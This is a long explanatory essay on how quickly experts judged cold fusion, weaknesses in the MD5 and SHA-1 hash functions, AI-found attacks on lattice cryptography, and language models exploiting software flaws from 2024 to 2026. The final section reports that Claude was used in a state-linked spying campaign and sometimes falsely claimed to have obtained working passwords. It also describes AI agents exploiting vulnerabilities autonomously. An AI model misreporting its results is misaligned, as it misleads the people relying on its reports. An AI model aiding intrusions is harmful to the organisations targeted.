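Fleischmann and Pons (1989), in *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, calculated that it would take a gas pressure of more than 10²⁶ atmospheres to force deuterium into palladium as strongly as their electric current did. They wondered whether nuclei under such compression might fuse. But that figure measures how hard the current drives deuterium into the metal, and is a poor guide to how close the nuclei get. According to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a review for the US Department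 of Energy, the nuclei stay at least 0.17 nanometres apart in palladium. In ordinary deuterium gas, the two nuclei of a molecule are only 0.074 nanometres apart, yet a sun's mass of the gas would produce only about one fusion a year.

The main evidence was heat. Some of the electrical energy leaves the cell in the deuterium and oxygen, which would give it back if they burned. For a current I and a voltage V, the heat that should remain is:

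expected heat = I × (V − 1.54)

At 1 ampere and 5 volts, the cell takes in 5 watts and should give off 3.46 watts of heat, so any heat beyond that counts as excess. But if a fifth of the deuterium and oxygen gas recombines inside the cell, it releases 0.31 watts of heat that an experimenter could mistake for a new source of energy. Fleischmann and Pons argued that little gas was recombining, because they had to replace heavy water at the rate expected if all the gas escaped.

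Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons reported 1.75 watts of excess heat from a palladium rod 4 millimetres thick. At higher currents they reported excess heat of more than 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for over 120 hours. They thought it "inconceivable" that anything but a nuclear process could be responsible. In one experiment a cube of palladium partly melted and destroyed the cell.

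Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* reported the claim that a cell produced four times as much power as it consumed. In Fleischmann and Pons's corrected table, only one column reaches that figure, and it assumes that a cell could run at 0.5 volts. Nathan Lewis, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), thought that voltage was about six times too low. The review lists no control experiments for Utah's heat measurements, such as running the same cell with ordinary water.

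### What one watt of fusion should produce

Two deuterium nuclei normally fuse in one of two ways, which are about equally common. One makes helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts. The other makes tritium (hydrogen with two neutrons) and a proton and releases 4.03 million electronvolts. The average is 3.65 million electronvolts, or 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A watt is one joule per second.

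- Fusions per second for one watt: 1 / (5.85 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 trillion
- Neutrons per second for one watt: half of that, or about 850 billion
- Neutrons per second for the 1.75-watt rod: about 1.5 trillion
- Neutrons per second that Fleischmann and Pons reported for such a rod: 40,000

Their count was therefore about 37 million times too low. People often say a billion times, which is right for their highest heat figures.

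Even the reported 40,000 neutrons a second did not survive scrutiny. Water gives off gamma rays of a known energy when it absorbs neutrons, and the Utah paper showed a peak at that energy. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) pointed out that the peak was narrower than that type of detector could produce and lacked a feature that should accompany it. Fleischmann and Pons then published a fuller spectrum, which they said came from a cell producing 1.7 to 1.8 watts of excess heat. Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues (1989) used that spectrum in *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates* to calculate that the cell had emitted at most 400 neutrons a second, nearly four billion times too few to account for the heat.

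Fleischmann and Pons acknowledged in their paper that the heat did not match the fusion products, and attributed most of it to an unknown nuclear process. Their supporters suggested that deuterium nuclei fused into helium-4 and passed the energy to the metal as heat. Normally only about one fusion in ten million makes helium-4, and that reaction gives off a powerful gamma ray. Even if all the fusions made tritium, the tritium would strike other deuterium nuclei and produce about 100 million neutrons a second for each watt. The claim therefore required fusion to occur at room temperature and to leave almost none of its usual products.

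### Caltech, MIT and Harwell

Caltech's work began the day after the press conference, when two young chemists in Lewis's laboratory built a cell based on a newspaper story. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes how this grew into a project of about twenty people. Caltech's physicists put the first cell in a neutron detector 100,000 times as sensitive as Utah's and detected nothing. Charles Barnes, one of the physicists, was disappointed and then relieved, because a cell that produced a watt by fusion would have been dangerous to stand near.

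The chemists built more cells with each new rumour about the recipe. They tried thicker rods, purer palladium, cast palladium and metal from a Texas group that had reported heat. One recalled that they had "believed in cold fusion 100 percent". They got excited whenever the neutron count jumped, so the physicist Stephen Kellogg bet them pennies that the next total would match the normal background, and he always won.

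Lewis's group also copied Pons's cell from press photographs, using his finger for scale. They found that the bubbles did not stir the liquid enough to keep it at one temperature, so a badly placed thermometer could show heat that wasn't there. Lewis presented the results to the American Physical Society in Baltimore on 1 May. *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989), the team's paper in Nature that August, reported no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium.

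The MIT group ran two matched cells for about 200 hours, one with heavy water and one with ordinary water. They found no difference in heat, but this was not a very strong test, because their instrument could not detect less than about 40 milliwatts and the Utah group's figures implied only 79 for a rod that thin. The search for radiation was far more sensitive. Neutrons at the rate the Utah group claimed would have raised the count in one detector to 650 times the background, but the count did not rise.

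At Harwell, Britain's atomic energy laboratory, David Williams's team measured heat in 11 cells for up to 33 days. They used palladium rods, beads and ribbons, and ran control cells with ordinary water or platinum. They found no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or gamma rays.

Physicists at the University of Utah tested Pons's own cells and reported the results in *Limits on the emission of neutrons, γ-rays, electrons and protons* (Salamon, Wrenn and colleagues, 1990). The Energy Research Advisory Board cited an early version of the paper in its review. In 67 hours, the physicists detected no neutrons above background and set an upper limit of one neutron per second on the emission from any cell. Ordinary fusion at that rate would produce about a trillionth of a watt.

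### The early confirmations

Some laboratories reported success that spring. Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then retracted the claim after finding that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. An Italian group at Frascati saw bursts of neutrons from titanium in deuterium gas, but could not confirm them later. In May, Fleischmann and Pons said they had lost confidence in their own radiation measurements, though Pons stood by the heat results.

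Robert Huggins's group at Stanford reported heat from heavy water but not from ordinary water, which was better evidence than Utah's. His colleague Walter Meyerhof analysed the experiment and blamed the result partly on a failure to stir the solution, according to the American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989). Huggins did not withdraw his result, and two groups at Texas A&M University did not withdraw theirs.

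By November the Energy Research Advisory Board's panel had listed five groups with written reports of excess heat and thirteen that had found none. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a real effect that appeared in about a quarter of attempts would give roughly the same split, and so would a measurement that often goes wrong. The missing radiation was much stronger evidence against fusion, because nobody who reported heat found nearly enough fusion products to explain it.

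### "They did it wrong"

Defenders of cold fusion replied that the critics had used the wrong palladium or too little current, ended their runs too soon, or prepared the metal's surface badly. This is an example of what Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. The reply was not absurd, because electrochemistry takes skill and the Caltech group repeatedly found that it had the procedure wrong.

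The panel compared the successful and unsuccessful experiments and found no difference in materials or method that explained the results. Groups had reported excess heat with palladium from many suppliers, with currents lower than those in many failed attempts, and sometimes after only a few hours. When they sent their cells or materials to other laboratories, the heat usually did not appear. The panel visited several laboratories and never saw a cell that its owners said was producing excess heat at the time.

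The defence became more specific in the 1990s, when Michael McKubre's group at SRI International, a research institute in California, found heat only when the palladium held more than a certain amount of deuterium, according to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*. The MIT rods held about 0.75 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, which may have been too little. Insufficient deuterium is a fair criticism of some failed searches for heat, but Fleischmann and Pons had not specified a threshold. It also doesn't explain why cells that did seem to produce heat emitted so little radiation.

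### The reviews of 1989 and 2004

The panel had a draft verdict by July 1989, less than four months after the press conference, and published its final report in November. It found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source or of a nuclear cause for the heat. It admitted that it could not disprove every claim, since supporters could always blame a failed experiment on some unknown factor. Some sudden bursts of heat remained unexplained. The panel opposed any special programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments.

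In 2003 a group of scientists asked the Department of Energy to review cold fusion again. *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) summarises what the 18 reviewers concluded. The excess power was typically a few per cent of the power supplied, small enough for calibration errors to matter. Experimenters had found helium-4 in five of sixteen cells that produced heat, but at levels so close to the background that leaks could explain it. One reviewer thought the evidence for nuclear reactions was conclusive, but most did not. None recommended a federal programme, though nearly all would have considered good individual proposals.

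### Fusion in metals since 2019

Google later spent about $10 million on a new investigation by several North American universities and laboratories. Its first report, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), said the work had "yet to yield any evidence of such an effect". The researchers still wanted to study palladium holding very large amounts of deuterium, because they had found that state hard to reach and maintain.

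Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia, who led that work, then tried a different approach, firing deuterium ions into palladium while an electrochemical cell loaded more deuterium from the other side. His team reported in Nature in 2025 that the loading raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%. The apparatus produced about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia. The result is evidence that electrochemistry can affect fusion when an ion beam is already causing it, a much smaller claim than the one made in 1989.

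Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, found that as they lowered the energy of their beam, the fusion rate in palladium and titanium stopped falling at about 2,000 electronvolts. At the lowest energy, 250 electronvolts, the rate was more than 10¹⁸ times what theory predicts for bare nuclei. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets*, a preprint from the same year, argues that such fusion happens between nuclei that have almost come to rest in the metal.

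These results weaken the argument that a metal can't greatly increase the rate of fusion, but they don't support Fleischmann and Pons's explanation of the heat they reported. Even 250 electronvolts is thousands of times the typical energy of a nucleus at room temperature, and when Karahadian and colleagues ran the electrochemical cell without the beam, they detected no fusion. They identified fusion by the protons and neutrons it ordinarily produces, the kind of radiation that was missing in Utah.

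### Why months were enough

Cold fusion conflicted with theory at least as badly as Noddack's suggestion of fission had, but this time laboratories around the world began testing it within hours. The equipment was cheap, the claimed effect was large, and fusion leaves products that physicists can detect in tiny amounts. Physicists could question the claim before agreeing about the heat, because the original paper reported far fewer of these products than fusion would leave if it produced that much heat.

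LK-99 was rejected even faster, in less than four weeks. In July 2023 a South Korean team posted papers claiming that this compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen superconducted, or carried current without resistance, at ordinary pressure and up to about 127°C. They showed a sharp drop in its resistance and a video of a sample partly floating over a magnet. Other laboratories could make the material in a few days. The chemist Prashant Jain recognised that the drop occurred at the temperature where copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples, changes structure. Other researchers showed that ordinary magnetism could explain the partial floating, and a group in Stuttgart grew pure crystals that barely conducted electricity. The critics could explain what the Korean team had seen, but nobody has found one error that accounts for all the reports of excess heat from palladium.

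### What it cost

The panel estimated that American laboratories spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion in 1989. A slower verdict could have cost more. Physics Today reported that the University of Utah's president wanted $25 million to $40 million from Congress towards a $100 million institute. It also reported that a congressional subcommittee had agreed to move $5 million from conventional fusion research, but the full committee refused.

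The rejection also made the subject disreputable. The Google-funded researchers wrote that it had led to "the disqualification of the subject from further study", and the stigma probably discouraged some useful work on metals that hold a lot of hydrogen. But physicists interested in stars and giant planets continued to study fusion in metals by firing deuterium beams at metal targets. They found that a metal's electrons help nuclei fuse more than theory had predicted.

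## Weaknesses in the MD5 and SHA-1 hash functions, 1996 to 2017

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash value. MD5, which the American cryptographer Ron Rivest introduced in 1991, produces 128 bits. SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995, produces 160. Programs use hash values to identify files, and treat two files with the same hash value as identical.

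In 1996 a German cryptographer found a partial weakness in MD5 that put nobody at risk. Other specialists correctly took it as a warning within months, about as quickly as physicists had judged cold fusion, but some companies were still using MD5 in 2008.

### Collisions and signatures

A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash value. Collisions must exist, because there are endless possible messages and only 2¹²⁸ possible MD5 values. Designers try to ensure that nobody can find one.

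Digital signatures depend on it being hard to find collisions, which are pairs of documents with the same hash value. Signing a long document directly would be slow, so the signer's software hashes it and signs the hash value with a secret key. The signature is therefore valid for any other document with the same hash value. A fraudster who can produce collisions could write a harmless contract and a harmful one that share a hash value, get the first signed, and attach the signature to the second.

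To misuse a signature that already exists, the fraudster would instead have to match one particular hash value. This is called finding a second preimage, and on an ideal 128-bit hash function it takes about 2¹²⁸ trials. A collision takes only about 2⁶⁴, because any message may match any other:

- Messages tried: 2⁶⁴
- Pairs among them: about 2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ / 2 = 2¹²⁷
- Chance that a given pair matches: 1 / 2¹²⁸
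- Expected number of matching pairs: 2¹²⁷ / 2¹²⁸ = 1/2

When the expected number of matches is one half, the chance of finding at least one is about 39%. By the same arithmetic, a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. A computer that tried a billion messages a second would need nearly 600 years to try 2⁶⁴ messages.

### Dobbertin's partial collision, 1996

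MD5 processes a message in 512-bit blocks. It starts with a fixed value, mixes in the first block to get a new value, mixes the second block into that, and so on. The last value is the hash value. The mixing step is called the compression function.

In May 1996 Hans Dobbertin, of the German Information Security Agency, announced a collision in MD5's compression function. Two different blocks gave the same result from the same starting value, and a PC could find such a pair in about ten hours. But the starting value was not the one MD5 uses, so he had not found a collision in MD5 itself.

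Dobbertin (1996), in *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack*, explained that the attack did not yet work from MD5's own starting value. Extending it would take hard work, but he expected that someone could do it. He wrote that the attack "does not yet threaten practical applications of MD5, but it comes rather close". He advised designers to stop putting MD5 into new signature systems and to use SHA-1 or RIPEMD-160, a European function, instead.

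Dobbertin had good precedent for thinking that MD5 was now "at the edge". Rivest had used that phrase to describe its predecessor, MD4, after cryptographers broke two of its three rounds, and in 1995 Dobbertin broke all three.

RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company for which Rivest had developed MD5, largely agreed. Robshaw (1996), in *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5*, told the company's customers to expect full collisions, perhaps soon, and to keep MD5 out of new products that needed collision resistance. Existing products could change "when practical and convenient", as part of the normal release cycle. He explained that old signatures were safe, because forging them would take a second preimage, and that systems using MD5 only to store hashed passwords were safe too.

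The warning also reached technically minded users. Visser, in *Collisions in the MD5 compression function*, explained the result to an internet newsgroup and thought that new versions of the email encryption program PGP should replace MD5. But no full collision followed, and in November 1997 Back, in *dobertin & md5*, asked a mailing list whether Dobbertin had published more and how big the threat was in practice. By 2003, anyone who had taken "soon" literally could have called the warning a false alarm.

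### Wang's full collisions, 2004

In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang of Shandong University and three colleagues presented full MD5 collisions at a conference in California. Anyone could check them by running MD5 on both messages. The first examples failed because the team had put the bytes of MD5's starting value in the wrong order, but the team produced correct ones within days.

Doubters now made the weak objection that the colliding messages were meaningless strings of bits, which nobody would sign. If the same text is added to the end of two colliding messages, their MD5 values still match, and many file formats can hide a meaningless string from readers. In 2005 Magnus Daum and Stefan Lucks used this to give the same MD5 value to two readable documents, a letter of recommendation and an order giving the same person access to secret files.

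Lenstra (2005) noted in *Further progress in hashing cryptanalysis* that the 2004 attacks mostly affected functions that cryptographers already knew to be weak. He advised everyone to stop using MD5 in certificates, the signed files used to confirm websites' identities, unless they had verified that other safeguards were adequate.

Each step had given attackers more control:

| Year | Starting value | Colliding messages |
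|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Two different values | The same block both times |
| 1996 | One value, but not MD5's own | Two different blocks |
| 2004 | MD5's own | Two different messages, both gibberish |
| 2007 | MD5's own | Two messages, each beginning with text of the attacker's choice |

### The forged certificate authority, 2008

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that a certain key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and each browser has a list of authorities it accepts. Anyone who could pass as an authority could therefore impersonate any secure website.

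According to slides by Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, researchers had published a theoretical attack on certificate authorities in 2007. Carrying it out against a real authority still required predicting details that the authority would add to a certificate, such as its serial number. On 30 December 2008 the slides' team, which included Lenstra, announced that they had done it. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) described a forged authority certificate that all common browsers accepted. The team had bought an ordinary website certificate and moved its signature to the forgery. As a precaution, they gave the forgery an expiry date that had already passed.

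Finney (2008) gives the team's main figures in *MD5 considered harmful today*, a summary for a mailing list. The computation ran on 200 PlayStation 3 game consoles. Six certificate authorities were still signing with MD5, including one under the name of RSA Data Security, whose laboratory had advised against MD5 in 1996. About 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates the team collected had MD5 signatures, and RapidSSL had issued 97% of those.

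VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for new RapidSSL certificates the same day. The quick change suggests that the earlier delay was unnecessary. Browsers already accepted SHA-1, so an authority could have switched in 2004 and let its old certificates expire. But it had little reason to hurry, because a forged authority can impersonate any website, so most of the harm would have fallen on other companies' customers.

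### Flame, 2012

In 2012 security researchers found Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It could spread by posing as a Windows update signed by Microsoft. Flame's makers had used an MD5 collision to forge the certificate behind that signature.

Microsoft had responded publicly to the 2008 forgery, but one of its licensing services was still issuing certificates signed with MD5. Microsoft withdrew the certificates involved within days of the discovery and stopped the service from issuing certificates that could sign software.

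Marc Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 forgery, examined the fake certificate and concluded that Flame's makers had used an unpublished form of the attack. Users who waited for a public demonstration against their own system were therefore assuming that attackers were no further ahead than academics. A weak hash function also can't be patched quickly, unlike most of the software flaws that AI models now find, because everyone who uses it has to move to another.

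### SHA-1, 2005 to 2017

Dobbertin and Robshaw had both recommended SHA-1 as the replacement for MD5. Finding a collision in an ideal 160-bit hash function takes about 2⁸⁰ trials. In February 2005 Wang's team announced a method for SHA-1 that needed about 2⁶⁹, or 2,048 times fewer. Cryptographers call a hash function broken when any attack needs fewer trials than the ideal, even if it would take too much computation to run, so SHA-1 was broken by that definition.

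Nobody had produced a SHA-1 collision, and the computation needed to find one was beyond any academic group. Still, Lenstra within weeks advised using a stronger function, SHA-256, in all new designs. The US standards agency, NIST, told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010, then extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Certificate authorities agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016, and Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting them in January 2017.

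On 23 February 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two PDF files with different contents and the same SHA-1 value. The attack took about 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations, equivalent to roughly 6,500 years of work on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics card, which the team spread across many of each. Web users had been slow to stop using SHA-1, but this time the main protections were in place just weeks before the demonstration.

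### Do attacks only get better?

Cryptographers often say that attacks only get better, and in one sense this must be true. Finding a new method doesn't stop an old one from working, so the computation needed for the best known attack never increases. Computers also get cheaper. But users need to know whether a given attack will become practical, and they can't infer that from these facts alone.

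MD5 and SHA-1 are the cases people remember, and both attacks became practical. Others did not:

- **MD5 pseudo-collisions.** In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found the result in the first row of the table above, and RSA Laboratories sent its users a note about it (Kaliski (1993), in *Pseudocollisions in MD5*). Dobbertin judged that it brought nobody closer to a real collision, and he used a different approach. Someone who took it as a warning about MD5 was right about the outcome and wrong about the route.
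- **MD2.** By 1996 cryptographers could produce collisions in an older function, MD2, if they left out a checksum that it adds to each message. Robshaw wrote that the checksum had stopped them "at the very last hurdle". In 2009 the best published collision attack on the full function still took about 2⁶³ trials, barely better than the ideal 2⁶⁴.
- **MD5 preimages.** Robshaw expected collisions to have little effect on MD5's other uses. The best published method for finding a message to match a given MD5 value, also from 2009, takes about 2¹²³ trials. It is 24 times faster than the ideal and completely impractical.
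- **AES.** In 2011 researchers found an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, that was about four times faster than trying every key. It has not led to a practical attack in public.

Some announced attacks also turn out to be wrong. In 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind several new encryption schemes, and others found a fatal error in it within about a week. According to the security company Keyfactor, a later argument seemed to threaten similar schemes, but about two weeks afterwards Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that it could not lead to an efficient attack.

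These cases are too few and too well known to give a base rate. But they suggest that the rule is most useful for deciding whether a switch is worth the effort. If a replacement is available and easy to adopt, even a modest chance that an attack will improve is reason enough to use the replacement in new products. In 1996 Dobbertin had stronger evidence than the rule alone. His attack ran on a PC, only one identified step remained, and the same techniques had already broken a close relative of MD5.

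### The lattice results of 2026

Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break the encryption and signature systems that most of the internet has long used. In 2024 NIST published replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. They use lattices with extra algebraic structure to save space and time, but cryptographers have long wondered whether that structure might help an attacker.

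In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had found a much better attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was considering, and a smaller advance against a shortened version of AES. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to attack. Qtonic Quantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, though they had known about the attack since June. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, but nobody depended on it, so it was far easier to abandon than MD5.

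An attack published in November targeted the structure that the standards use. On 16 November Anthropic gave several cryptographers results that an internal version of its model Claude had found. Rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, one of the oldest systems still in wide use (Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. One gives a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

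The attack is an advance in how the cost grows. Each structured piece of the lattice has a size, n. Earlier attacks had a cost that grew roughly exponentially with n, while the new one is "quasi-polynomial", with an exponent that grows only with the square of the logarithm of n. An illustration with invented constants shows why such an attack can be a breakthrough and still be useless:

| n | Old attack: 2 to the power n/2 | New attack: 2 to the power 16 × (log₂ n)² |
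|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

The new attack has a large advantage when n is very large, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of cryptographers who saw the results early, estimated that attacking the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even after the panel used AI models to make the attack more efficient. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding more pieces of the same size, so n stays at 256.

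### How cryptographers read a result that breaks no standard

The panel thought it "reasonable to expect that the attack will be improved in the near future", and said a key question was whether the improvements would make the standards any easier to break. This is a more careful form of the old rule, because an attack can improve enormously and still not matter. Researchers would have to reduce the work by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰ to get from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to even 2¹⁰⁰. Wang's first attack on SHA-1 reduced the work by a factor of 2¹¹, and twelve more years of research reduced it by about another 2⁶. A new line of attack may improve much faster than that, but the remaining gap is far larger than the one Dobbertin faced.

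The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended the highest security level that each application can support, and hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. It wanted NIST to standardise more varied designs and users to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly, an ability that many users of MD5 had lacked. A year earlier, NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) had surveyed ways to build such systems.

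Other specialists differed mainly in tone. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change was the greater risk. He also thought cryptographers should reassess the standards' strength. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) joked that the attack would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also saw no immediate threat but warned against dismissing the result.

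In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) found the episode reassuring if anything, because AI companies were evidently examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and this was the best they had found. This is fair evidence, but its strength depends on how hard the companies looked and whether they published everything. The panel asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Without such reports, outsiders see only the successful attacks.

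On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organisations to move to those standards faster. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, NIST also promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older systems.

Part of the urgency came from a separate disclosure the day before. US security agencies had said that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). They did not name the systems. The National Security Agency gave its users a list of methods to remove, and Valsorda inferred from it that the 256-bit elliptic curves protecting much of the web were probably broken or much weaker than people had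 thought. Outside cryptographers had no way to check these discoveries, whereas anyone with a computer could check Wang's collisions in 2004.

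## Language models and hacking, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 researchers at the University of Illinois reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, could exploit a software flaw without human help if it was given a description of the flaw. The security researcher Chris Rohlf replied that the model had probably copied published attacks. His criticism of the experiment was sound, but within two years models could do what he had doubted GPT-4 could do.

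A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that someone could take advantage of, and an exploit is a working way to do so. An attacker needs both. Software makers issue patches for known flaws, but many users install them late, so a flaw can stay useful to attackers long after it becomes public.

### The Illinois study

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly known flaws in free software, including website plug-ins and a ticket-reservation system, and ran the vulnerable programs on isolated machines. GPT-4 worked as an agent, meaning it could use tools and act on the results. The researchers gave it a web browser, a command line, web search and a code editor, and prompted it to be creative and not give up.

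| Model and information | Average success per try | Success within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a description of the flaw | 40% | 87% (13 of 15) |
| GPT-4 without the description | Not reported | 7% (1 of 15) |
| Nine other models with the description | 0% | 0% |

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in a third of the cases, but it could exploit only one of them. With the descriptions, each successful exploit cost about $8.80, and the researchers estimated that a human expert would cost $25.

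Fifteen flaws is a small sample. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, 13 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The sample was not random, because they could use only flaws they managed to reproduce.

### Rohlf's objections

The researchers had ruled out memorisation for 11 of the 15 flaws, which became public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11. But the model could have looked up how to exploit them. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. The US government's database of flaws linked to each of these exploits, most of which were only a few lines long.

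Nobody could check whether the agent had used them, because the researchers did not publish their code or the model's outputs. They also withheld their prompt on ethical grounds, though they offered it on request. Rohlf thought releasing the prompt, code and outputs would have endangered nobody, and that secrecy mainly hurt defenders.

He proposed a better test, giving GPT-4 the description but no web access. He tried this on one flaw, and the model failed because the description left out a necessary detail. One attempt is weak evidence, but the researchers could easily have done the full test. Repeating all 75 runs without web search would have cost about $264 at their reported $3.52 a run.

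The study therefore gave almost no evidence that GPT-4 could devise an exploit, since a model that could only follow published instructions might have scored just as well. It was better evidence of a more modest ability, carrying out an attack that took dozens of steps, which none of the other nine models managed even once. Real attackers can search the web too, so this ability could help them against anyone who was slow to patch. In *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, a mailing-list discussion of Rohlf's article, Koshy (2024) wrote that the important thing was how fast exploits came compared with patches, and thought that the people doing the patching were losing.

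### From one study to all models

Rohlf had already criticised an earlier paper by the same group, in which GPT-4 hacked 11 of 15 test websites. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024), he pointed out that they had not compared the model with existing automated tools, some of which had done similar work for years. When the researchers tried the agent on about 50 real websites, it found one flaw, which was harmless.

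In April, Rohlf wrote that there was "still little evidence" that models could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws, which was a fair summary at the time. He also rejected the idea that AI models were dangerous for computer security. He limited this to "current state of the art models", but his headline omitted this limit. He claimed, without giving measurements, that models could help defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers.

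Others went further or were less precise about dates. ITPro covered the Illinois study under the sweeping headline *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*. In September, Gregory (2024) quoted a practitioner who called language models a "co-pilot for hacking", more useful for teaching a person than for hacking automatically.

These were reasonable descriptions of the models of 2024, but a badly designed demonstration of an ability is not evidence that models cannot gain it. Fang and colleagues had noticed that their agent tended to pick one type of attack and never go back to try another. They suggested dividing the work among several agents, and their group soon did so. Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* reprints the abstract of the follow-up paper, which reports that teams of agents could exploit real flaws without being given a description of them.

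### The evidence of 2025

Tests whose answers nobody had published could settle the question the Illinois study had left open. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones. The developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had helped to find another SQLite flaw, which attackers knew about and were preparing to use. The next month it announced 20 more flaws in popular free software. The flaws were real, but a list of successes does not show how often Big Sleep failed.

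DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a fairer test in its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used free software, and seven teams entered programs that had to find and repair them without human help. As in the ImageNet contest, the organisers kept the answers hidden and each team wanted its own method to win. In the final, in August 2025, the programs found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. The 54 were more than three quarters of the planted flaws, compared with 37% found in the semi-final a year earlier. The programs also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about. But the teams combined language models with older testing tools, so the results do not show what the models could have done alone.

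In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. It also reported that Claude had sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its account.

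By the end of 2025 Rohlf's description of the models was out of date. Many maintainers of free software were still sceptical, partly because of their daily experience. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had spent much of the year complaining about invalid bug reports written with AI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of organisations, and kept it from the public because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. The group, called Project Glasswing, was to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, and Anthropic offered its members up to $100 million in free use. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic described the model as a "leap" in both finding and exploiting flaws.

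The restricted release protected the public if Anthropic was right, but it also kept most outsiders from testing the claim. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so some suspicion was natural. Sceptics, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, doubted that the model was as big an advance as the announcement suggested. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests, and that its release had not led to disaster. A few weeks without disaster were only mild evidence against the danger, since attackers need time to learn what a new tool can do.

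The security start-up AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. This was a good reason to doubt that only Mythos Preview could have found them. But AISLE gave its models the relevant piece of code, and finding a flaw there is much easier than finding it in an entire program. The result would also mean little if the small models were just as likely to call harmless code dangerous.

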